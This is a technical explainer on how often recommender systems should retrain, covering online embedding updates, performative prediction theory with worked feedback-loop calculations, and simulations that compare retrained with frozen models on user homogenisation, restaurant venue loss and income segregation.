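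To save memory, LiveUpdate leaves the main embeddings unchanged and learns a small correction to each recently active one. For an embedding of 16 numbers, it might store only four numbers for the correction and multiply them by a table of four rows and 16 columns, shared by all items, to get 16 small adjustments. This works because embeddings tend to change in a few common directions. In the Criteo data, between three and six directions accounted for 80 percent of the variation.

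The serving machines share their corrections from time to time. If two machines have learned different corrections for the same item, the system keeps the one from the higher-numbered machine and discards the other. Every hour, a full set of weights from the main training system replaces the accumulated corrections.

The team tested LiveUpdate on stored logs, with updates every 10 minutes. Their baseline sent all changed weights at the same interval. The table shows the average difference in AUC over an hour, in percent.

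| Method | Avazu data | Criteo data | ByteDance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19 | −2.24 | −1.29 |
| Send only the largest 10 percent of changes | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| LiveUpdate, standard version | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.12 |

All versions of LiveUpdate gained between 0.04 and 0.24 percent. In a separate two-hour run on the ByteDance data, its lead began to narrow after about 45 minutes as small errors built up, and recovered after the hourly full weights arrived. So the local training still depended on slower training elsewhere.

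On Criteo data, the loss from going without updates was 2.24 percent in LiveUpdate but only about 0.5 percent in Monolith's simulation. One likely reason is that Monolith began with five days of training, while LiveUpdate started from a model saved on the first day. A model with little training gains more from any extra data, fresh or not, so the loss from skipping updates depends heavily on how much training the model has already had.

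The team also projects a revenue gain of 1.6 to 4.1 percent, but it based this on what other companies earned from AUC improvements and didn't measure revenue itself. It offers little support for its statement that delays of more than five minutes measurably reduce user engagement. It cites Ktena and colleagues, whose remark about five-minute delays gives no figures and concerns the model's performance rather than engagement.

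### Noise, bursts and forgetting

Short update intervals let early, unreliable estimates affect what users see. Suppose an ad with a true click rate of 5 percent gets 40 impressions every ten minutes. It has a 13 percent chance of getting no clicks in its first ten minutes. Over a full day, with 5,760 impressions, those ten minutes would hardly matter. With 10-minute deliveries, the ad's score may fall after the first 40 impressions, and it may not get the rest, which is how video B lost its place.

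Shortening the update interval changes which training steps users see, but it doesn't make the training itself noisier. In Monolith's simulation, the training weights went through the same steps whatever the interval. The size of those steps matters a great deal.

Google's model used a separate step size for each feature. McMahan and colleagues explain the idea with coins: if the step for each coin is one divided by the square root of its number of flips, a coin with 4 flips gets a step of 0.5 and a coin with 10,000 flips gets a step of 0.01. Compared with a single step size, per-feature step sizes reduced the gap between the model's AUC and a perfect score by 11.2 percent, and the engineers considered even a 1 percent reduction large. The drawback is that a new ad gets its largest steps when the model has the least data about it.

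Twitter's engineers trained continuously partly because special events and new campaigns can shift click rates suddenly. A short update interval lets a model catch up with a breaking story, but once the story ends, the model has to unlearn what it picked up. A model updated daily might have missed the whole episode, losing the benefit but also having nothing to unlearn.

When data is sparse, further training can increase a model's error. Garcia and Clayton (2026), in *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation*, tested a method that keeps its weights fixed and recalculates a user's embedding after every rating. On Amazon music ratings, with about 1.3 ratings per user, its typical error stayed near 1.05 through 30 batches of new data, while the error of a standard method that refits its weights to new ratings rose from 1.50 to 1.93.

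The result was different on KuaiRec, a dataset with responses from about 1,400 users to nearly all of 3,300 videos. Garcia and Clayton's fixed weights did better at first, but a method that adjusted its weights with each batch overtook them around the twelfth batch and finished with an error of 0.809, compared with 0.818 for the fixed weights. The gain from fresh weights seems to depend on how much a service learns about each user and item between updates.

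A model that learns mainly from recent events may also forget patterns that will return, such as holiday shopping. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a way to measure this. Stability is how well a model keeps what it learned before, and plasticity is how well it adapts to something new. They train an old model on an earlier period and a new model on both periods, then test each model on held-back data from each period:

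stability = 1 − (old model's score on old data − new model's score on old data)

plasticity = new model's score on new data − old model's score on new data

A stability of 1 means that retraining left performance on the old data unchanged. Lower values mean that the model has forgotten something.

Lavoura and colleagues tried this on Goodreads book reviews from 1,488 users, with 2013 as the old period and 2014 as the new one. To create a sudden change, they gave half the books in the 2014 data new identifiers, so the algorithms would treat them as new. The score was the share of users whose held-back book appeared among the model's top 20 suggestions.

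| Algorithm | How it recommends | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKNN | Finds users with similar histories | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| BPRMF | Learns embeddings for users and books | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| NeuMF | Combines embeddings with a neural network | 1.008 | 0.276 |

The algorithm that adapted least also kept its old performance best, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off. Only BPRMF did worse on the old data after retraining, while the other two did better. BPRMF's loss of 1.1 percentage points amounts to about 16 users, which could easily be chance. Lavoura and colleagues acknowledge that the new model had an unfair advantage on the 2013 test because it was also trained on what the same users read later. The plasticity scores also need caution, because the old model could not recommend the relabelled books.

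The experiment probably understates forgetting in online training, because the new model trained on both years together, whereas a model on a stream trains on each event once. The experiment also compared algorithms rather than update speeds. Engineers could use the same two scores to compare copies of one algorithm with different update intervals, although the results would still come from stored data that the models couldn't influence.

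### Setting the schedule

A company can estimate the value of a shorter interval by replaying its own logs as Liu and colleagues did, with realistic delays for labels, training and copying. Without those delays, the replay may overestimate the gain in the live system. A shorter interval would help little at a service like Yandex Music, where most of the lag comes from other steps.

A system can retrain on a regular schedule or only when its predictions show signs of getting worse. *When to Retrain* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that a regular schedule is more robust when new models take a long time to reach service. This makes sense because a model that starts training only after something has changed may arrive too late to help. The best policy also depended on whether the model was learning from each new example between retrainings, so advice from batch systems may not apply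 to online ones.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues combine both approaches for stored user histories in Yandex's search advertising. They recalculate a user's summary whenever that user clicks an ad and refresh everyone else's once a week, which focuses computing on users whose histories have just changed.

Some companies also check each update before using it. The recommender in *Trinity* (2026) serves users who are new to part of a service, and their behaviour is so volatile that a day of fresh data can make the model worse. Its engineers accept a new version only if it improves AUC and its predicted number of clicks stays close to the actual number. If a model predicts 100 clicks and gets 130, the ratio of actual to predicted clicks is 1.3, and a new version that moved the ratio much further from 1 would fail. When a new version fails either check, the previous one stays in service.

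A check like this can catch a bad batch of data, but it needs enough recent outcomes to be reliable, which limits how short the update interval can be. If the current model chose the items that produced those outcomes, the data is confounded and the check is also biased towards models similar to the current one.

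## Calculating whether retraining damps or amplifies a model's influence

A model can pass every check like Trinity's while its influence on users' responses grows, so a company that wants to know the size of that influence has to calculate it separately. The theory for doing this is called performative prediction. Performativity is a deployed model's influence on the data that engineers later use to train or test it.

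### Models that fit the data they cause

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data comes from a fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces that source with a distribution map, a rule that gives the data people would produce under each model a company might deploy. For a video service, the map would show how long viewers would watch each video under each model. The company never sees the whole map, only data from the models it has deployed.

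A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from its use. Retraining it on those data therefore produces the same model.

A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin's chance of landing heads is 70 percent plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is 76.7 percent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. With a forecast of 90 percent, the coin lands heads only 80 percent of the time, but the average squared error is lower, at 0.170 compared with 0.179. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Plain retraining would not find this forecast, because each round fits the latest data without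 accounting for how the new forecast will change the coin's bias.

Some maps have no stable model. If the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is one half or more, and 1 otherwise, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues therefore limit the map's sensitivity, ε, defined so that moving the model's parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε units. When a model predicts a single number and the penalty is squared error, retraining converges to one stable model if ε is less than 1. For other penalties the limit is γ/L, where γ is the penalty's minimum curvature and L is the maximum rate at which its slope changes. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ.

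They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing, so the guarantee covers only weak influence. It also assumes that the map never changes, meaning that the same model would produce the same data in January and in June. No video service meets that condition, if only because people keep uploading new videos.

### A formula for one video

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July, uses a more specific map, which makes it possible to follow the loop round by round. One of Hardt's examples is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. Let f(t) be the prediction in round t. The average time that people then spend watching is:

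average watch time = αf* + βf(t)

The first part doesn't depend on the model. Hardt calls f* the stable signal, which might be the video's quality, and α is the signal's strength. The second part is the model's influence. The feedback coefficient, β, is how much of the current prediction returns in the next round's outcomes. Here β is positive because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, and people then watch them for longer. It can also be negative, as when a forecast of light traffic attracts drivers and slows the road down.

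Retraining looks for the prediction a that gives the smallest average value of:

(a − observed watch time)² + δa²

The second term is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, and the engineers choose its strength δ. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which means 2(a − average watch time) + 2δa = 0. Solving for a gives the average watch time divided by 1 + δ. Putting in the first equation gives the rule for getting from one round to the next:

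f(t+1) = [αf* + βf(t)] / (1 + δ)

The loop is at rest when f(t+1) equals f(t), which happens at:

f = αf* / (1 + δ − β)

Subtracting this resting value from both sides of the rule shows that each round multiplies the prediction's deviation from the resting value by β/(1 + δ). The deviation shrinks toward zero if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and grows if β lies outside that range.

Without regularisation, a β of 0.5 halves the deviation each round, a β of −0.5 halves it and reverses its direction, and a β of 1.05 increases it by 5 percent. A loop that damps deviations can still amplify the model's influence. With β at 0.9, deviations eventually die away, but the prediction settles at ten times the stable part.

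In this formula, β covers only how people respond to a video once they see it. In Hardt's analysis, the model can change how often each video appears in any way without affecting the result, as long as no video disappears completely and the data are unlimited. Video B, in the first example of the loop, disappeared after ten unlucky impressions, which could happen even with β at zero. The formula therefore misses one of the main ways a recommender shapes its own data.

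### When the weaker item wins

The next example uses invented numbers and no regularisation. Item A has a stable part (αf*) of 1.0 minute and a β of 0.5. Item B has a stable part of 0.8 minutes but a higher β of 0.7, perhaps because its thumbnail works especially well at the top of the page. In the first round, the model trains on viewing that no model has influenced.

| Round | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
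|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.360 |
| 3 | 1.750 | 1.752 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.026 |
| Resting value | 2.00 | 2.67 |

B overtakes A in the third round and stays ahead. The predictions settle at 2 minutes for A and 2.67 for B, which is exactly how long people then watch each one. An accuracy test would therefore show no error, and the ranking that puts B first would score higher on AUC or a similar metric.

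If the company had trained the model once and stopped, the model would have kept predicting 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. People would have watched A for 1.5 minutes and B for 1.36, so A would have stayed ahead in both predictions and viewing time. In this example, then, the reversal comes from retraining, not just from the model's influence.

Hardt is more optimistic. He writes that if a click is 90 percent display ranking and 10 percent item quality, repeated optimisation will eventually settle on quality. That holds when β is the same for every item, because retraining then multiplies every stable part by the same number and keeps their order. The same paper covers the case where β varies between items, in which the resting values need not follow the stable signal. Real items probably differ in how much a prominent position helps them, so the optimistic conclusion needs evidence about those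 differences as well as the average β.

Regularisation can restore the items' order in this example. With δ at 0.5, both items settle at 1.0. With δ at 1, A settles at 0.67 and B at 0.62, so A is ahead again. Regularisation usually keeps a model from fitting noise, but here it limits how much of each prediction feeds into the next round.

These predictions are too low, though: with δ at 1, each is half the time people actually watch. Advertising systems routinely correct predictions that are too high or too low, and an engineer might likewise double these before using them. But if the platform then displays videos according to the corrected predictions, the correction cancels the regularisation, and the loop returns to 2.0 and 2.67.

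In a ranked feed, halving every score leaves each video in the same position, so it can't change how prominently any video appears. Hardt proposes rescaling the whole list of predictions to the same overall size after each round. If β is the same for every item and not negative, the predictions then line up with the stable signal however strong the feedback is. The mismatch is measured by the tangent of half the angle between the two lists, and each round multiplies it by at most β/(α + β). With 90 percent ranking and 10 percent quality, that factor is 0.9, so cutting the mismatch by 90 percent could take 22 rounds. The proof doesn't cover items A and B, because their feedback coefficients differ.

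### Estimating β from three versions

The formula would be of little practical use if nobody could measure β. Hardt shows that three successive versions of a model are enough, because each change in the prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the change before it. Rearranging gives:

β = (1 + δ) × (third prediction − second prediction) / (second prediction − first prediction)

Item A's first three predictions were 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75. The changes are 0.5 and 0.25, so with δ at zero, β is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The stable part is the second prediction minus β times the first, which is 1.5 − 0.5, or 1.0. This calculation works even if the loop doesn't converge, so after two rounds of retraining a company could in principle calculate whether its model's predictions will settle and, if so, at what value.

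The estimate assumes that people's response follows the equation, with the same stable part and the same β in every round. It also assumes that each version is completely refit to data from the version just before it, with enough data that chance doesn't affect the result. The prediction must also change between the first two versions, or the formula divides by zero.

Small changes can distort the estimate of β. If item A's stable part rose from 1.0 to 1.1 before the third round because someone famous mentioned it, the third prediction would be 1.85. The estimate of β would then be 0.35/0.5, or 0.7, and A would look just as prone to feedback as B. Chance can also distort the estimate. If the second prediction happened to be 1.6 instead of 1.5, the third would be 1.8 and the estimate 0.33. Hardt points out that the method doesn't work when the stable part and β change over time, unless one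 knows something about how they change. That is hard to know on a service where a topic can rise and fall within a day.

Evidence from live systems is also lacking. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, who survey the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), know of no dataset that records how real people responded to a series of deployed models in the way a distribution map requires. Researchers instead invent the map or add an invented response to real data. The survey also notes that the usual map depends on a model's exact parameters, whereas users see only the model's output. Hardt's map avoids this problem because the response depends on the prediction.

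### The same day at different speeds

So far, a round could last ten minutes or a month. To find out whether faster retraining makes amplification worse, we have to specify how long each round lasts.

In this second illustration, β is 1.05, there is no regularisation, and the model starts the day with a small deviation from its resting value. With one full refit a day, the deviation is 1.05 times as large by the next morning. With a full refit every half-hour, it grows by 5 percent 48 times and ends up about 10.4 times as large (1.05^48), which looks like strong evidence against fast training.

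But online training doesn't refit the whole model every half-hour. It takes small steps from where the model already is. If each update moves the prediction a fraction η of the way to where a full refit would put it, the deviation is multiplied by:

1 + η(β − 1)

With 48 updates that each move 1/48 of the way, the daily factor is (1 + 0.05/48) to the power of 48, or about 1.05, which is almost the same as for one full refit.

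A fourth schedule isolates the effect of the update interval. The model takes the same 48 small steps, but the company deploys the new weights only at the end of the day, so all 48 steps train on responses to the morning's model. Together the steps move the model 64 percent of the way to a full refit, and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.03. The table also shows each schedule with β at 0.5.

| Schedule over one day | Deviation after a day, β = 1.05 | Deviation after a day, β = 0.5 |
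|---|---|---|
| 1 full refit | × 1.05 | × 0.50 |
| 48 full refits | × 10.4 | Practically zero |
| 48 small steps, delivered every half-hour | × 1.05 | × 0.60 |
| 48 small steps, delivered once | × 1.03 | × 0.68 |

The update interval alone therefore doesn't determine the amplification. The two schedules with half-hourly deliveries and a β of 1.05 differ by a factor of ten because the model relearns everything 48 times a day under one and roughly the equivalent of once a day under the other. Delivering the same small steps more often does increase the growth, from 3 percent a day to 5 percent. This effect is larger when feedback is stronger. With β at 2, more frequent delivery raises the daily growth factor from 1.6 to 2.7.

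When β is below 1, faster retraining makes the loop settle sooner but doesn't change the values it settles at. Items A and B would end at 2.0 and 2.67 on any of these schedules. A fast loop would put B ahead of A sooner, which matters for videos that are popular for only a day or two.

Most of Monolith's training probably resembles the small steps, since each half-hour brings little data compared with what the model has already learned from. New items may be an exception, because a model with a separate step size for each feature, like Google's, takes its largest steps on them. If each half-hourly update moved a new item halfway to a full refit, a β of 1.05 would multiply a deviation by 3.3 in a day. A service's loop could then be well-behaved for established videos but much faster for videos uploaded that morning.

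Small steps also distort the simple estimate of β. If the true β is 0.5 and each update moves 1/48 of the way, successive changes in the prediction have a ratio of 0.99. Someone who applied the three-version formula to half-hourly weights would conclude that the loop was close to running away.

Growth at a constant rate can't continue forever, because people have only so many hours to watch videos. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a result about no-regret training methods that covers strong influence of any form. The average penalty of a no-regret method approaches, over time, that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a company picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have fitted the resulting data better. Gradient descent, the standard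 method of training in small steps, is no-regret under common conditions.

In the earlier case where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, a model that moved in small steps would hover around one half. About half the outcomes would be 0 and half 1, and no fixed forecast could have done better. Farina and Perdomo think this partly explains why common training methods don't produce runaway loops.

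The result is only partly reassuring, because a stable model can still make extreme predictions. If β is 1.05 and the system caps its predictions at 100 minutes, a model that always predicts 100 is stable, because people watch for longer than that and 100 is the closest permitted prediction. The theorem also applies to a model chosen at random from past models, whereas a recommender normally serves the latest one.

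### How fast users respond

All four schedules assume that people respond fully to each new version before the next update. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the standard theory does not specify how long this response takes. Drivers may settle into a new pattern within hours of a change in route forecasts, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a bank's new model treats them.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds memory to the theory, so that the next data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In one version, behaviour moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its full response in each round. In the example of 48 full refits, if viewers cover only 1/48 of the distance in each half-hour, the deviation grows by a factor of about 1.05 over the day instead of 10.4. The result would be the same if viewers responded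 instantly and the model moved slowly instead.

Recommendations probably produce both kinds of response. Giving a video a more prominent position can change what someone watches within seconds. A habit of opening the app for a certain kind of video takes longer to form, and a change in the person's interests may take longer still. If the model retrains every ten minutes, its new training data can reflect all of the first response but only a small part of the others.

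Slow responses don't always make a loop safer. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1, plus ε times the last outcome, plus ε times the current prediction. Without the last-outcome term, retraining would converge whenever ε is below 1, but with it ε has to be below 0.5, because retraining sets each prediction equal to the last outcome and the two effects add up. If ε is 0.6, every round multiplies a deviation by 1.2. A company that measured only the immediate effect of its predictions would get 0.6 and wrongly conclude that the loop was safe.

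Brown and colleagues tested whether it helps to wait for users to catch up before retraining, using a simulation of loan applicants based on the records of 18,357 people. One group of applicants responded to the current version of the bank's model, another to the version before, and a third to the version before that. The bank retrained either every round or every third round, once all three groups had caught up. Waiting needed fewer retrainings except when the response was very strong, but retraining every round took less time overall at every strength they tried. Their proof for this setting covers weaker responses and shows that both schedules lead to the same stable model, so it gives no evidence that waiting leads to a better result.

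### Deploying after every example or after many

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares fast and slow deployment using two methods that take one small training step for each new example. Greedy deploy releases the updated model after every step, while lazy deploy takes many steps on examples collected from the same deployed model before releasing the result. This comparison is similar to the one in the last two rows of the table above.

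Greedy and lazy deployment are both guaranteed to reach the stable model under the same limit on sensitivity, but they differ in how quickly they get there. For a given number of examples, greedy deployment tended to do better when the model's influence was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong.

Part of the reason is that greedy deployment moves the target with every step. In the simplest simulation, the model estimates an average that equals 10 plus ε times its own published estimate. With ε at 0.2, the stable estimate is 12.5, and publishing hardly changes the average. With ε at 0.9, the stable estimate is 100, and the average rises by 0.9 each time the estimate rises by 1. The gap between the estimate and the average, which guides each step, is then only a tenth of the distance to the stable estimate, so noise in single examples easily hides it. Lazy deployment holds the target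 still while it averages out the noise, then moves most of the way to that target.

A second simulation used loan applicants who changed their financial records to suit the bank's model. Greedy deployment did better when applicants could barely change their records. When they could change them far beyond the range the theorems cover, lazy deployment did much better, and waiting longer between releases helped further. Lazy deployment also needs far fewer releases, which is useful when each one is expensive.

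This is the closest the theory comes to showing that fast deployment is worse under strong feedback. The proofs give only upper limits on each method's error, so they can't establish which method is better, and the ranking rests on the simulations. "Better" here also means closer to the stable model, which in the first illustration ranks the weaker item first, so reaching it sooner doesn't help users.

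The set-up also differs from a real recommender in its timing. Greedy deployment releases a model after every example, which no system described earlier does. Lazy deployment waits for more examples before each release than the last, so its update interval keeps growing, whereas companies usually keep theirs fixed. In both, each response arrives immediately, without the delayed clicks and purchases that complicate labels in practice.

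### When people adapt to the ranker

The response in these models is automatic, but some people, such as creators and advertisers, study a ranking system and change their behaviour to benefit from it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the outcome then depends on whether the system updates faster or slower than those people adapt.

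If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can study it and write messages that get past it. The filter's owner moves first and the spammers respond. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a message that beats today's filter may fail by tomorrow. A sensible spammer then has to plan for how the filter will react, so the spammers lead and the filter follows. This has happened in ride-sharing, where drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then came back.

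One might expect the company to lose from giving up the first move. In two standard prediction problems that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, it never does, and neither do the people on the other side. Their linear example works like this when the true effect of a feature has a weight of 1 and people can inflate the feature by up to 2 units without changing the real outcome:

| | Company updates slowly | Company updates quickly |
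|---|---|---|
| How much people inflate the feature | 2 units | 1 unit |
| Weight the model gives the feature | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average rise in people's scores | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Company's prediction error, beyond unavoidable noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |

People facing the fast company inflate the feature less because inflating it further would make the model discount it. They get higher scores with less manipulation, and the company gets a more accurate model. If people can inflate the feature by at most 1 unit, the two columns are identical.

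This suggests that fast retraining could discourage some forms of gaming on a video service but encourage others, such as organising a burst of early clicks to set off a predictable reaction, as the drivers did. The theory treats everyone on one side as a single player who learns well over time, and it assumes that the company can tell how fast they adapt. Competing creators may not behave like that. The analysis also leaves out ordinary viewers, most of whom aren't trying to get a particular score, so an arrangement that suits both the platform and its creators may still be bad for the audience.

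### Outside influences on the data

In most of the theory, every change in the data comes from the model. On a real service, people also respond to news, holidays and what their friends send them. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, June 2026) splits the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that doesn't. If the part that doesn't respond makes up a share w of the data, the model's influence is weighted by 1 − w, and the limit on sensitivity is correspondingly looser.

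This makes a large difference in the second illustration. If 10 percent of the viewing data came from people the ranker did not influence, for example because they opened the video from a friend's message, the effective β would fall from 1.05 to 0.945. The 48 full refits would then shrink a deviation to about 7 percent of its original size instead of multiplying it by 10.4. Loops close to the limit are very sensitive to small changes in where the data come from, which is one argument for collecting data that the ranker did little to shape.

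The outside part helps only if it is fairly steady. Lee and Zrnic measure how far retraining falls behind a moving stable model, and their bound grows with the total distance that model travels. They tested this on simulated responses based on credit-card customers. Increasing the outside group's share made retraining more successful when the group stayed the same, but less successful when it changed at random every round. In the changing case, each new model fitted a situation that had already passed.

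The results are weaker for greedy deployment, which releases a new model after every example. For lazy deployment with enough examples per release, the shortfall per round is guaranteed to fade over time as long as the outside changes gradually die down. Lee and Zrnic could prove this for greedy deployment only when those changes die down quickly. They don't know whether greedy deployment is actually worse or whether a better proof would close the gap.

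## Measuring what retraining adds by comparing it with a frozen model

Running the same recommender twice on the same users is a more direct way to measure what retraining adds, and it doesn't require estimating β. One copy retrains on users' responses to its own recommendations. The other, called the frozen control, trains once and keeps its weights. Both copies influence what users choose, but only the retrained copy learns from choices it has influenced.

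Comparing a retrained model with a frozen one is hard on a real service. The frozen model goes out of date, which explains part of the difference in their results. A service also can't show the same person two different feeds at the same moment. A simulation can give both models identical users whose tastes stay constant, but the results then depend on how realistic those users are.

### A hundred users whose tastes never change

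Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Before choosing, users knew roughly 98 percent of each item's utility, meaning its value to them.

Users also favored items near the top of the list. The simulation multiplied each item's known utility by its position to the power of −0.8, and the user chose the item with the highest result. This reduces the tenth item's score to about 16 percent of its known utility, so the user prefers it to the first item only if its known utility is more than six times as high. The recommender influenced users only through this ordering.

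Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary algorithms:

- Popularity recommends whatever the most users have chosen.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to a user's past choices.
- Social filtering uses the choices of a user's contacts.
- Matrix factorisation learns embeddings for users and items from everyone's choices.

They added two benchmarks, a random order and an ideal order based on each user's true utility.

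With single training, users spent 50 rounds choosing among new items in random order. The algorithm then trained once and made recommendations for another 50 rounds. With repeated training, the random stage lasted 10 rounds, and the algorithm retrained on all the data so far in each of the remaining 90. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 rounds, but these stages add up to 100.

Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how alike users' behaviour became. The index is the number of items that two users both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two users each chose 10 items and 4 are the same, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. The researchers paired each user with the one the algorithm rated most similar. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers subtracted the index that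 the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations. If ideal recommendations would have given the pair in this example 2 shared items, their index would have been 2/18, or 0.11, and the excess would be 0.14.

When the model was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, but this excess similarity then faded. With repeated training, the excess kept growing under every algorithm except the random one, without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility than the ideal recommender would have given them also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour.

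In this simulation, users' viewing histories grew more alike even though nobody's tastes changed. A company that saw the same pattern could therefore be wrong to conclude that its users had come to want the same things.

Repeated training also made randomly paired users more alike. The popularity algorithm had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest.

Chaney and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly choices were spread across items, which overlap between users doesn't show. The coefficient is 0 when every item gets the same number of choices and approaches 1 when one item out of many gets nearly all of them. It equals the average difference in choices between two items picked at random (the same item can be picked twice), divided by twice the average number of choices per item. Four videos with 1, 1, 1 and 7 views have a Gini coefficient of 0.45. Matrix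 factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated their choices on fewer items. The published Gini results cover only repeated training, so they don't show how much retraining added to the concentration.

Even the overlap comparison doesn't isolate retraining completely. The model that trained once had 50 rounds of data free of its own influence, while the retrained model had only 10. Users of the retrained model also spent 90 rounds with recommendations instead of 50. The model that trained once could recommend only items that existed at that time. Since users never chose an item twice, they gradually used up its best suggestions, and the new items that the simulation mixed into every list became relatively more attractive. This could explain part of the fading. A cleaner control would freeze the model after the same 10 rounds and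 let it keep scoring new items.

### Rebuilding the simulation from its description

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) introduced a software package for simulating recommenders and used it to repeat the experiment. They worked from the published description without asking for the original code. They ran 400 trials of each algorithm in each condition, compared with 10 in the original, and each trial lasted 100 rounds.

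The main result held up in the replication. Users became much more alike with repeated training than with single training, and the random recommender produced about as much overlap as the ideal one. After single training, however, the excess overlap disappeared in the original study, while in the replication it fell under some algorithms and kept growing, but more slowly, under others.

One possible reason is that Lucherini and colleagues couldn't tell whether a new item in the original simulation stayed in a user's list permanently or appeared for only one round. This could affect how quickly users move away from an old model's suggestions. They found that such details mattered, and tried many versions before choosing the one whose results were closest to the original. The replication is therefore less independent than its 400 trials might suggest. It shows that the published description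 can produce the reported pattern, but other reasonable readings of that description might not.

The same team then let simulated content creators adapt by shifting, after each round, towards the kinds of items that users had just chosen from them. Creators made a narrower range of items over time under every recommender, including the random one, which learns nothing. The effect was stronger under the popularity and social algorithms. A shrinking variety of videos on a real service is therefore weak evidence about retraining, because creators who follow their audience can narrow the catalogue without it.

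### Restaurants that drop out of the data

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, October 2026) uses a proper frozen control and much more realistic behaviour. It simulates restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, using the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area. The schedules come from six months of phone location data, repeated to cover about three years. Residents keep the dates and lengths of their trips, and the recommender determines only where they eat.

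For each food trip, the system offered up to 20 venues within a realistic distance, and the resident chose one, favouring those with higher scores. One version of the system was retrained every week on the previous four months of visits. The frozen version was trained once, on the first four months of real visits. Everything else was the same for both versions.

Weng and colleagues counted a venue as lost if no simulated resident had visited it in the previous three months. They averaged the share of lost venues over the last six months of the simulation, and calculated how much of it came from retraining:

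share due to retraining = (share lost with retraining − share lost with the frozen model) / share lost with retraining

In Boston, the UR-POI algorithm, which recommends the places a resident already visits most, lost 45.8 percent of venues with retraining and 15.1 percent without. Retraining therefore accounts for 30.7 of the 45.8 points, or 67 percent of the loss. The table gives the Boston results for all four main algorithms.

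| Algorithm | How it ranks venues | Lost with retraining | Lost when frozen | Share due to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 45.8% | 15.1% | 67% |
| ItemKNN | Venues with similar visitors | 21.0% | 5.1% | 75% |
| UserKNN | Visits by similar residents | 61.8% | 19.3% | 69% |
| Markov | Where people usually go next | 47.1% | 12.0% | 75% |

Across the four areas, these algorithms lost 21 to 71 percent of venues with retraining and 5 to 30 percent without it. Retraining accounted for 55 to 75 percent of the loss in every case. In Boston, the frozen model's losses levelled off within weeks, while the retrained model's kept growing for all three years. Weng and colleagues say every algorithm lost at least a fifth of venues, but a neural network they tested only in Boston lost 17.8 percent.

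The same mechanism removed video B from the feed in the earlier example. If a restaurant gets no visits for four months, it disappears from the training data, and the retrained model stops recommending it. In the main simulation every resident always follows the recommendations, so nobody can rediscover the restaurant by walking past. When Weng and colleagues let residents keep some of their real choices, fewer venues disappeared. The losses were also heaviest in neighbourhoods that already had few visits.

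A "lost" restaurant is one that the simulated residents didn't visit for three months, not one that closed. These residents are a sample of the population, and everyone else in the location data kept visiting as before. Many small restaurants would go that long without a visit from so few people by chance. The frozen control helps to account for this, because restaurants can go unvisited by chance there too.

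The simulation also caps each venue's visits at 1.5 times the residents' real visits in the matching week. Taken literally, this gives a quiet restaurant no capacity in any week when no resident really went there, which makes small venues fragile in both versions.

Retraining also discards data older than four months, while the frozen model always keeps its original four months of data. The share due to retraining therefore includes the effect of discarding old data. A model retrained every week on its whole history, as Chaney and colleagues' was, might lose fewer venues.

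Weng and colleagues also measured how evenly residents shared venues with people from four income groups. Their score is 0 if a person's time is split evenly among the groups and 1 if it all goes to one group:

segregation = 2/3 × the sum of the four differences between each group's share and 1/4

For shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the differences add up to 0.40 and the score is 0.27. In the real Boston visits, the average score was 0.291. UR-POI with retraining raised it to 0.353. The frozen version raised it less, so about three-quarters of the increase came from retraining.

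But retraining lowered segregation under UserKNN and Markov, which send people to places that others visit, and barely changed it under ItemKNN. Retraining strengthened the tendency that UR-POI, UserKNN and Markov each already had.

UR-POI also predicted people's past visits more accurately than the other three algorithms, because people often return to familiar places. So a company choosing an algorithm on accuracy alone would have picked the one that increased segregation most.

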